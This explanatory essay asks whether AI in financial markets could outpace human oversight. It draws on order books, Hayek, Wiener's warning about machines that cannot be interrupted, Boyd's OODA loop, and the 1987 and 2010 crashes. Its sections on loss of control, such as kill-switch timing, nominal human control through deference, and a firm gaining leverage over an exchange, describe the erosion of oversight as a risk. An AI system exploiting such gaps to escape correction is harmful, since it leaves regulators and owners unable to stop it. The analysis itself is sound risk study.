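# Could AI in markets outpace human collective decision-making, and what would losing control of economic institutions look like?

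## How markets decide, and what it means to control them

In a market, many people decide separately what to buy and sell, and their combined decisions set prices. In financial markets, computer programs now make many of these decisions. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second and holds positions only briefly. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, are newer.

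Some people fear that AI systems in markets could observe, decide and act faster than the firms, exchanges, regulators and legislatures meant to govern them. In the worst version, people stay formally in charge of economic institutions but can no longer change what those institutions do. This fear combines several claims, which are easier to separate after seeing how an ordinary price forms.

### The order book

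An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reported that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. A trader sends in an order with a quantity and a price limit. The order trades at once if someone on the other side has already offered an acceptable price, and otherwise it joins the list. Orders with the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest usually trades first.

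The book below is a shortened version of one in Hasbrouck's *Securities Trading* (2024), a draft textbook.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.11 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.10 | 400 |
| Buy | $50.05 | 1,000 |
| Buy | $50.04 | 500 |
| Buy | $50.03 | 400 |

The highest buying price, $50.05, is the bid. The lowest selling price, $50.10, is the ask, and the five-cent difference is the spread. Suppose an investor wants to sell 1,200 shares and will take as little as $50.04. The first 1,000 shares go to the buyer at $50.05 and the other 200 to the buyer at $50.04, who still wants 300 more. The bid is now $50.04 because the sale used up the top line of the buying side, even though there was no news about the company and nobody announced a new price. An order to sell 1,900 shares at any price would have emptied all three buying lines, and the next buyer might have been waiting at $50.02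 or at $45.

Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold at once without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues cite an older definition that also includes how fast prices recover from a random shock. Much liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. They risk being left with many shares they never wanted, and they risk trading with someone who knows more than they do.

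Traders can generally cancel a waiting order any time before it trades, so nervous market makers can withdraw theirs and liquidity can disappear without a single sale. On the old trading floors, traders shouted their bids instead, and Hasbrouck recounts the convention that a bid stood "as long as the breath is warm". Half a second was clearly within the convention and five minutes clearly outside it. He also plots how the bid for a fund that tracks 500 large American companies moved during one and a half seconds in May 2022. It changed many times, and some of the changes reversed so quickly that they show up only as spikes.

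### Hayek on prices and knowledge

Orders also carry information, whether or not they trade. If a bid for 20,000 shares appeared in the small book above, the other traders would suspect that somebody badly wanted the stock, and some would change their own prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek built a general argument on this kind of effect in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), answering Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of socialism with central planning.

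Hayek argues that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows about a half-empty steamer, and a factory manager knows about an idle machine. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, and it is lost when officials compile statistics. A planning board would therefore lack it, however clever its members were. The people on the spot have to make the decisions, and they need some way to fit their plans to everyone else's.

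Prices supply it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Users of tin do not need to know which. They see a higher price and economise, makers of substitutes see more demand, and the adjustment spreads through people who mostly never learn the cause. Hayek conceded that these adjustments are probably never "perfect" in the economist's sense. His claim was that people move in the right direction, and do so quickly, since he took the economic problem to be mainly one of rapid adaptation to change. (Whether AI weakens the argument, by letting one system gather far more of the scattered knowledge, is in dispute.)

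Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied a case that comes close to a test of how markets decide. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 on the morning of 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Four listed companies had built or serviced the main parts of the shuttle. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in one of them, Morton Thiokol, because sellers far outnumbered buyers. By noon the other three had lost roughly 3 to 6 percent of their value. They partly recovered, finishing the day down 2 to 3 percent, while Thiokol finished down almost 12 percent. In June, after more than four months of work, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold.

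This is impressive, but it is one event, and the researchers say they could not identify the traders who brought the information to the market, although engineers at Thiokol had known of the problem and had advised against launching that morning. They also note that Thiokol's $200 million fall in value roughly matched what the disaster later cost it. I would not rely on that match, because most of that cost is an assumed 10 percent profit on a contract the company decided not to bid for.

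The commission explained the failure, down to the material of the seals and the chain of command that let the launch go ahead. Share trading could not provide such an explanation, which an engineer can use to build a safer rocket.

In his essay, Hayek also praised the price system for working without "conscious control" by anyone. Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing an opaque system that makes major decisions and that critics fear may prove impossible to control, then identifies it as the US stock market. Nobody has ever controlled a free market in the sense of choosing its prices, so AI could not take that kind of control away. But people do have the power to set the rules, halt trading, cancel trades and shut out a firm.

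### Who can step in, and how fast

The first layer of that power is the trader, who needs perhaps a second or two to notice a price and react to it.

The risk desk comes next. Its staff watch a firm's total exposure and do not answer to the trader. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, sets out their tools. A firm must have a kill switch, a control that cancels its orders and stops it from sending more, though the regulation's minimum is that the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The people who read the alert have no fixed deadline but must respond "in a timely manner". Alerts about possible market manipulation are slower, due at the start of the next trading day.

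An exchange sees the orders of all its members. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, gives trading venues the same five seconds to generate an alert. Exchanges can also halt trading, either automatically under a rule or by their own decision. According to the American investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, US exchanges keep each stock within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 1986, officials on the New York floor had to judge for themselves whether to halt trading in Morton Thiokol, and the halt came 13 minutes after the Challenger explosion.

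Regulators take months or years to make a lasting rule because it requires consultation and testing, though they can issue an emergency order much sooner. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell 9 percent in about ten minutes and then rebounded, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved price bands for stocks in 2012, according to the broker TD Ameritrade. Under the SEC's timetable, the bands were due to cover the first stocks from 8 April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

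Legislatures are slower still. The European directive behind the rules on kill switches dates from 15 May 2014, and the European Commission adopted the detailed regulation 26 months later, on 19 July 2016. That does not include the time spent negotiating the directive.

A legislature can be far slower than a program that reacts in a millisecond and still control it, because a legislature never has to respond to an individual order. It has to write rules soon enough for faster layers to apply them. The 15-second band, for example, was decided in 2012, and machines carry it out every trading day. The slow layers are in trouble when new kinds of danger appear faster than they can write rules for them.

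These layers must also cover longer hours. Five US exchanges are due to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*, though their SEC approval is conditional (Walia, 2026, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*). Nasdaq's president warned in a LinkedIn post that liquidity is "significantly lower" overnight (Doherty, *Nasdaq joins exchanges seeking to offer 24-hour equities trading*). The same sell order will therefore tend to move a price further at 3 a.m. than at noon. Nasdaq also plans price bands for the night session, according to dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Moves To Nearly Round-The-Clock Trading With New 23/5 Schedule*.

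### Three meanings of "outpace"

The claim that AI will outpace human decision-making in markets most plainly means that it will react faster than people. Reaction time can be measured, and in much of trading, programs have been faster for a long time.

A faster decision isn't always a better one, because a program can be the first to sell on a false rumour. Even a fast, correct answer can be incomplete. After the Challenger disaster, traders marked down the right company within the hour, but it took an investigation to learn what had to change. To show that a system decides better, we have to compare its outcomes with the goals people actually had, and in economic policy people often disagree about those goals.

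The last meaning is gaining power, in the form of resources or authority, faster than others can respond. For example, a firm's programs might come to supply most of the liquidity in a government bond market, even if they weren't the fastest and didn't make especially good decisions. Once the exchange could not switch them off without freezing the market, the firm would have power over the exchange. It could gain that power over several years in which every trade was harmless.

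Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A measurement in microseconds says almost nothing about who could refuse whom.

### Control as a matter of timing

The people formally in charge of an institution have lost control of it when they can no longer stop, correct or reverse what it does without causing intolerable harm. A government can always close a stock exchange, for example, but that power is of little use if closing the exchange would ruin the country's banks.

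For sudden failures, there is a simple timing test. People keep control if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm,

or if they can undo the harm afterwards. The left-hand side is their decision cycle, the time from an event to their own completed response. (The American military thinker John Boyd described conflict as a similar cycle, the OODA loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.)

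Harm in markets can sometimes be undone. Hasbrouck explains that on the Chicago trading floor, two traders who had bypassed a better bid could agree to cancel the trade or correct its price. Reversing a trade is harder after settlement, which transfers the money and shares and is meant to be legally irrevocable, and harder still if the buyer has already sold the shares to someone else.

An invented case shows how the test works. A broker runs a program that trades several hundred stocks. After a faulty update, it begins repeatedly buying 100 shares at the ask and immediately selling them at the bid. With a spread of five cents, each round trip loses $5. The program makes 800 round trips a second, so the firm loses $4,000 a second. It has $1.2 million of spare capital, so it has 300 seconds before serious harm.

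Without an automatic stop, an alert appears after five seconds, but there are other alerts on the screen, and staff take until the end of the first minute to see that this one is real. They need four more minutes to find the faulty program, reach the head of risk and agree to shut it down, then another 30 seconds to cancel the orders and disconnect. The firm loses $1.32 million in 330 seconds and fails the test by half a minute, even though everyone worked as fast as they reasonably could.

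If the firm had an automatic stop that disabled the program after 8,000 round trips, the stop would trigger after ten seconds, at a loss of $40,000. The staff would be no quicker than before, but their delay would no longer add to the loss. If the program ran twice as fast, the firm would lose $2.64 million relying on staff alone, but still only $40,000 with the automatic stop, which would trigger after five seconds. A limit on the number of trades works at any trading speed, which is a good reason to prefer it to a faster alarm.

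Such a stop catches only the kinds of fault its designers thought to count, so it may miss a program that loses money in a more varied way. Stopping can also do damage, since a firm that withdraws takes its liquidity with it, and many firms may withdraw at once. The European Commission regulation therefore requires that a firm be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading. The test also depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as serious harm, and often nobody knows the time to harm until it has passed. The test is of little use against the bond-market firm above, because at no point should an alarm have gone off.

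People can still control a market when they don't place the orders themselves, and European law already assumes this. Nobody has to approve each order, but people set the limits on price, size and number of messages, and a program that has hit its limit on repeated trades stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A trader who watches every order is still not in control if a fault can ruin the firm in five minutes and stopping it takes five and a half.

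The FCA reviewed how well ten trading firms keep to these rules. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* gives 21 August 2025 as the date the findings were published. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations well, but that compliance varied significantly and the regulator found shortcomings in how firms govern, test and deploy their algorithms.

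## Wiener's warning and Boyd's decision loop, 1960 to 1995

The worry that people might lose control of machines by being too slow is older than electronic trading. The mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured on it in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted version the following May. Wiener was known for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Some years later, the fighter pilot John Boyd began to work out how one side in a conflict can outpace the other. People now apply both men's ideas to AI and markets, though the two were describing different situations.

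### Wiener on machines that finish first

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that, because nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, people can always step in and change what it does. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that a machine no more intelligent than its owner, if it is faster over a limited range of work, can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it. By then, criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

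Wiener's evidence came from checkers. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and command of the board, so an opponent can learn its habits. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those. Its programmer writes the rule for learning but does not choose the new weights. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the man who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off a won game.

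Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because the person in charge of a fast machine may have no way of knowing when to use it. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. By this reasoning, the kill switch that European rules require is of little use without the alerts that go with it.

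His economic example is a bottle factory that someone has programmed for maximum productivity. A huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen in a factory that works at an ordinary pace, because the loss grows for as long as the owner doesn't know about it. In Hayek's terms, a falling price for bottles would have signalled the problem, but a program that maximises output ignores prices. The owner would have been saved if the program had been given a better goal and cut production itself, or if he had found out soon enough to cut it.

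Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He had been saying something similar for a decade. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote in a rejected 1949 draft for the *New York Times* that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask.

### Samuel's reply

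Arthur Samuel, who wrote the rebuttal, had also written the IBM checkers program that was Wiener's best example. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has passages from his reply, which appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

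Samuel admitted that the program regularly beat him. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported that Samuel attributed this to the computer's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds a detailed analysis that would take a person years. This explanation concedes much of Wiener's point, because a person would need those years to check the analysis step by step. A machine with no will can also still ruin the bottle manufacturer by doing exactly what he told it. Samuel mostly addressed whose intentions a machine carries out, while Wiener wanted to know whether anyone could catch a mistake in time.

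They did disagree about how well people would understand the machines they built. Samuel told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine's intelligence would amount to. He thought people would therefore stay on top, because they could build cleverer machines only by understanding more. His argument has held up badly, because developers now train large neural networks by a procedure they know well but cannot explain much of what the trained networks do.

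Samuel did not soften his criticism of Wiener. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a review, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later view as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. Two decades of experience supported him. But he also wrote in those drafts that computers had a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain, and a good record with machines that people could usually interrupt is little evidence about machines too fast to interrupt.

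### Boyd's loop

Unlike Wiener, whose factory owner has no enemy, Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who retired in 1975, started from conflict. He wrote very little and presented his ideas as slides, which he kept revising. Air University Press published the August 1987 version, with some later slides, as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

Boyd's briefing "Patterns of Conflict" begins with fighter planes. A plane that can lose and gain energy faster than its opponent can choose which fights to enter, and can make an attacker overshoot. Boyd generalised from this, writing that to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversaries "or, better yet, get inside" their cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

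Observation takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the effects of one's own earlier moves. Orientation means making sense of all this. Air University's *Errata* shows Boyd's full diagram, where orientation consists of genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. The diagram labels decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", because a decision is a guess about what will work and acting on it shows whether it was right.

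Suppose a pilot sees an enemy plane bank left. His training leads him to interpret the turn as an attempt to escape, so he decides to cut inside it. The enemy's next move shows the pilot whether he was right, and this feedback changes how he interprets the move after that. Orientation also guides observation and action directly, without an explicit decision. An experienced pilot already looks at the right patch of sky and may start turning before he consciously decides to.

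Most people picture the OODA loop as four steps in a ring, and Boyd himself encouraged a similar picture. According to the Slightly East of New blog post *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s and still described a plain sequence in 1989. He did not need a sketch until the early 1990s, when he was working on his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning ...", dated June 1995.

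In another set of slides, which Slightly East of New (2014) quotes, Boyd calls orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. If the enemy's left turn is bait and a pilot misreads it, sharper eyes or a more agile plane only get him to the trap sooner.

A side gets inside an opponent's loop when it changes the situation before he has finished responding to it. His action then fits a situation that no longer exists, and its odd results make the next round harder for him to read. Boyd valued speed because it keeps the opponent from forming a picture that matches events, so he overreacts to some things and underreacts to others. Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and also to stretch out the adversary's. A side can do the second without being fast, by obscuring what the adversary sees and interfering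 with what he does.

### Does the faster side win?

Boyd's early slides recommend a faster tempo, so the popular reading that the quicker cycle always wins has some basis. But Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, writes in his introduction that Boyd's "rapidity" includes knowing when to slow down. Michael Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, likewise reports that Boyd came to see the real advantage in disrupting an adversary's orientation.

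Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical fight in which side B runs through its loop faster, but side A can follow how B understands the fight and B cannot do the same to A. A therefore controls the pace, and the post argues that Boyd would have said A had the quicker loop. B might still recover if A failed to press its advantage. This reading is faithful to Boyd, but if "quicker" means having the initiative, then "the quicker side wins" is close to true by definition, and timing the two loops could not refute it.

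History gives some support to the emphasis on orientation. Hammond writes that American pilots shot down about ten enemy fighters for each loss in Korea, but that the ratio in Vietnam was closer to one to one. Raska lists unreliable missiles, patchy radar coverage and rigid tactics among the causes. In 1969 the US Navy set up its Top Gun programme of realistic combat training, and Raska says results improved dramatically. Better training probably made pilots faster as well as better at reading a fight, so we cannot separate the two effects in this episode.

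Other critics doubt that the loop describes organisations at all. Jim Storr, a British officer, calculated that an army division should take 36 hours to complete one loop, with at least 12 hours for planning and about 24 for carrying out the plan. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr's explanation was that armies observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions now and then. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites Storr among several critics and adds the complaint that Boyd's idea is hard to test or falsify. Defenders of the loop answer that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think.

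Armies have nevertheless adopted the speed-first version of the loop for AI. Johnson cites a US Defense Department report that proposes using AI to complete the decision cycle faster than an adversary. He also cites writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, who expect AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons.

Johnson argues that these plans automate the part that Boyd thought mattered most. A program learns from past data, so its judgements get worse where data are scarce. In the extreme case, nuclear war, it would have to learn from simulations. Johnson also cites research which found that people under time pressure and stress are more likely to defer to a machine's judgement. If a human supervisor defers, the machine makes the decision and human control is only nominal. Raska describes a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability have interpreted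 nearly every event before a commander hears of it.

Neither of them ran his own experiment to test these ideas. Johnson's claim that machines cannot handle new situations looks too strong after four more years of progress in AI. His point about deference has held up better, because people have more reason to defer to a machine that is usually right.

### The loop in a market

Hammond mentions that business schools around the world teach Boyd's ideas. Wiener had already written that nobody has a complete theory of contests such as war and business competition. How well Boyd's decision loop fits a market depends on who is competing with whom.

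Boyd's loop fits best when two traders compete for the same trade. Suppose a market maker is offering 400 shares at $50.10 when news arrives that makes them worth $50.30. She needs half a second to notice and cancel. A rival's program needs a thousandth of a second, so it buys all 400 shares first and gains $80 at her expense. Her offer was sound when she made it, but the news has made it out of date. She would still lose the $80 if she reacted in a quarter of a second, because only relative speed matters here. If this happens often enough, she may stop trusting her own reading of the market and withdraw, which would reduce liquidity.

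Traders also cloud each other's observations, as Boyd recommended. An investor who wants 20,000 shares will often split the purchase into many small orders, so that others don't notice the pattern and raise the price. Slow traders can do this as well as fast ones.

The contest hardly affects everyone else. A pension fund that pays four cents too much for a $50 share loses less than a tenth of one percent, and if it plans to hold the share for ten years, that loss is trivial compared with how good the company is. The fund and the fast trader work on such different time scales that neither is inside the other's loop in any useful sense.

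Faulty orientation can make a program's speed harmful to its owner. Suppose two programs both treat a falling price as a sign of bad news. One sells and the price drops. The other treats the drop as bad news and sells too, which seems to confirm the first program's interpretation. Both programs observe the price correctly and trade as intended, but they misinterpret what the price means, so faster machines would only bring them to a lower price sooner. A person who telephoned the company and learned that nothing had happened could buy from both at the lower price.

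Johnson seems to overlook this when he lists finance among the controlled, static, feedback-free settings where AI does well. That may be fair for some back-office work, but in trading, each order can change the prices that every program reads next.

Boyd's comparison mostly doesn't apply to a trading program and a regulator, because a market can be paused and its rules changed in ways that a dogfight cannot. An exchange can stop trading in a stock for five minutes, during which an advantage of a thousandth of a second is worth nothing. Staff can use the pause to find out whether there is any real news, which is part of what Boyd called orienting. The halt removes the slower party's disadvantage, provided that it comes early enough and does not cause worse harm than letting the market run.

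Most trading firms compete with each other, not with the regulator, and have nothing to gain from confusing it. The exceptions are manipulators, who must hide their patterns from the people watching for them, and firms that redesign their trading whenever a rule catches up with it. Wiener's account fits the other firms better than Boyd's. In his example, a bottle factory ruins its owner without opposing him. Similarly, a trading program can harm a market while following its instructions, before anyone has the information to step in.

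Boyd also described fast and slow parties on the same side. In a passage quoted by Johnson, he says that the cycle is longer at higher levels of organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole loses its coherence. This fairly describes a legislature that writes a rule for price bands and an exchange whose machines apply it within seconds. But a lower unit in an army is supposed to share its commander's purpose, while a trading firm has its own, so the slower level needs means of enforcement where a general might rely on shared intent.

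It is also hard to decide who should have the power to respond. Johnson draws on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations and argued that complexity calls for decisions by people close to the problem. Tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, calls for a fast response from the centre. Markets with many interacting programs have both features. A trading firm's staff know what their own program is doing, as Hayek's factory manager knows about his idle machine. But only the exchange can halt everyone at once, and it may have to do so before it knows what went wrong.

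### Whole societies as slow loops

People who fear that AI will outpace civilisation can explain the fear in Boyd's terms. Large groups take months or years to notice a problem, agree on what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An AI system might revise its plans many times in an afternoon. If larger organisations take longer to complete the decision loop, as Boyd thought, then a whole society takes the longest, and it would always be responding to a situation that had already passed.

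The slow pace of financial rule-making fits the first half of this. Wiener made a similar point on a larger scale about science, a process in which "50 years are as a day in the life of the individual". He observed that anyone working inside such a slow process can see only a small part of it. He thought two controllers on very different time scales would have trouble working together, whichever was faster.

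The second half does not follow so easily. Storr's objection applies to societies even more than to armies, because a society's journalists, courts, regulators and firms all watch and act at the same time instead of running one loop from start to finish. Some can act within minutes under powers that a legislature granted years before. Many firms also build and use AI, often against each other, so it is not one opponent with one plan.

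A society can keep up with new dangers even when each response is slow, if it can work on enough responses at once. Suppose that every new rule takes three years and a new kind of danger appears every year. A regulator that could work on only one rule at a time would fall further behind each year, having dealt with only three of nine dangers after nine years. A regulator with three teams could finish a rule a year and keep up indefinitely, though each rule would still take three years. Extra staff, or AI tools that help to draft and test rules, could therefore help a good deal even if public debate stayed as slow as it is now. But if new dangers appeared at a steadily increasing rate, any fixed number of teams would eventually fall behind.

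Even the regulator with three teams leaves each new danger uncovered for three years. That delay is tolerable only if any damage done in the meantime can be reversed. The United States could tolerate its long wait for price bands after the crash of May 2010 because prices had soon rebounded.

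## Automated selling, from the crash of 1987 to the Flash Crash of 2010

In October 1987, when people still handled most trades on the New York Stock Exchange, American share prices fell by almost a third in four trading days. Investigators soon suspected a selling rule called portfolio insurance. In May 2010, prices fell and recovered within about half an hour. Investigators again looked closely at a selling rule, but this time a computer program had carried it out.

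### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance is a rule for limiting losses. A fund chooses a floor for its value, holds plenty of shares while its value is well above the floor, and sells them as its value falls toward it. The protection depends on the fund being able to sell in time, at close to the last price, because no insurance company covers losses below the floor.

A hypothetical fund is worth $100 million and has a floor of $80 million. Under a simple version of the rule, it keeps three times the gap between its value and the floor in shares, here $60 million, and the rest in cash. Bad news then lowers share prices by 5 percent. The shares are now worth $57 million and the whole fund $97 million. The gap has shrunk to $17 million and the rule allows only $51 million in shares, so the fund sells $6 million worth.

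Suppose that every $3 million of selling pushes prices down by another 1 percent. The fund's sale lowers them by 2 percent, which narrows the gap again and forces the fund to sell another $2 million. That lowers prices by 0.7 percent, and the next round is smaller still. When the selling stops, prices have fallen by just under 8 percent instead of 5.

With three such funds in the same market, the first round of sales lowers prices by 6 percent, and all three then have to sell about as much again. They stop only when they have far fewer shares left, and by then prices have fallen about 26 percent. The bad news is the same, and each fund stays above its floor. The example leaves out bargain hunters, whose buying normally ends such a spiral.

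### What the Brady Commission found

President Reagan gave the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) 60 days to explain the 1987 crash. It became known as the Brady Commission, after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. Between the close of trading on 13 October and the close on 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 31 percent, and US shares lost about $1 trillion. On 19 October alone the index fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on 28 October 1929.

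The commission traced the first losses to news of a large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and of a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. These losses set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers, while a few mutual funds sold to repay departing customers. Other institutions expected more selling and sold first, which lowered prices and made the insurers sell again. On 19 October, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three insurers sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures, contracts whose value follows a share index.

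Selling in futures reached the stock market through index arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares behind them, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. After midday on 19 October, arbitrageurs could no longer use the stock exchange's automated order system for these trades, and both markets came close to free fall.

The insurers had adopted their rule because they expected to be able to sell. The commission called this an "illusion of liquidity", because the market could absorb limited sales but not everyone selling at once. Likewise, the rule is safe for one of my three invented funds partly because the others aren't using it. The commission recommended that a single agency coordinate the rules linking the markets, and that exchanges adopt trading halts.

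Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, were unconvinced by the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and arbitrage drive prices down in a spiral. They objected that its assumptions might not match how people really traded (CFTC, 1988). They thought the theory described, at most, a brief realignment of futures and share prices that was a result, not a cause, of a general change in what shares were worth.

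The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the index futures traded, ran its own inquiry. Its *Final Report* (1988) attributed some of the odd gaps between futures and share prices to trading delays and reporting lags. If a stock has not traded for an hour, an index still includes its old price, so futures can look too cheap when they are just more up to date. The point about old prices is sound, although the exchange had an interest in defending its product.

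By September 1988 there were so many conflicting studies of the crash that SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest compiled a bibliography. In a note to *October 19* (1988), he discussed comparing them to *Rashomon*, the Japanese film in which witnesses contradict each other, and wondered whether Zatoichi, the blind samurai, might fit better.

Only 3 percent of all publicly traded shares changed hands during the four-day fall in prices. The commission took this as a sign that the markets were fragile, but prices can also move a long way on little trading when most owners have changed their minds about what their shares are worth. The commission may still have been right about why the fall was so quick, even if the CFTC's staff were right about where prices were heading.

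### Cheaper trading, at least on average

Over the next two decades, electronic systems replaced most trading floors. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund that wanted to buy 30,000 IBM shares. The fund might once have paid a broker to stand on the floor and buy a little at a time, but a program could now do the same job more cheaply. In about ten years, algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing to roughly a third of US trading volume.

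Trading costs fell over the same period, but that could have been a coincidence. In theory, programs could have raised costs, because market makers may widen their spreads to cover their losses if fast traders can exploit out-of-date offers.

To find out which effect was stronger, Hendershott and colleagues used a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Specialists, the exchange's designated market makers, had published the best bid and ask by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began switching stocks in stages to a system that published them automatically whenever its order book changed. Faster quotes help programs more than people, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that were still waiting. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they used electronic message traffic as a proxy. For the largest stocks, that traffic rose from about 35 messages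 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005.

The change narrowed spreads on large companies' shares, and the researchers concluded that algorithmic trading had improved liquidity. They found no significant effect for smaller companies, though their test was weaker there.

Hendershott and colleagues were surprised to find that suppliers of liquidity earned more per trade. Suppose a market maker sells a share for 2.5 cents more than the midpoint between bid and ask. If the midpoint then rises by 2 cents because the buyer had better information, she keeps only half a cent. A program that updates its offers faster might charge 2 cents, lose 1 cent to better-informed buyers and keep 1 cent, so the supplier earns more even though the customer pays less. The researchers suggested that there was not yet enough competition among the best programs to make suppliers pass the rest of the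 saving on to customers.

This is good evidence that algorithmic trading made it cheaper to buy and sell shares in large companies, and the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Hendershott et al., 2011) gives the same main result. But the evidence concerns averages, which can improve even if rare failures get worse. For example, a pension fund might save a cent a share all year but find no buyers on the afternoon it most needs to sell.

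### 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 hit the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contract traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system, and each one was then worth about $55,000. Nobody had a formal duty to keep offering to buy or sell it. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the day. All times below are in New York time.

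Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 on 6 May, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints most of the staff's summary, also quotes a *New York Times* article that names the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Within the previous year, the company had made another sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five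 hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency traders had probably bought many of the first contracts, and had built up a holding of about 3,300. They rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so from 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, as they had in 1987, which spread the fall to the stock market.

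Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, with too few longer-term buyers, high-frequency traders began quickly reselling contracts to each other, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 percent to its low for the day, and standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, described a final fall of 12.75 points, over 1 percent, in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts.

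**At 2:45:28,** the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* how this safeguard, called Stop Logic, works. Some traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can set off the next. The system pauses trading if a chain of these orders would move the E-mini more than six points either way. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the new starting price.

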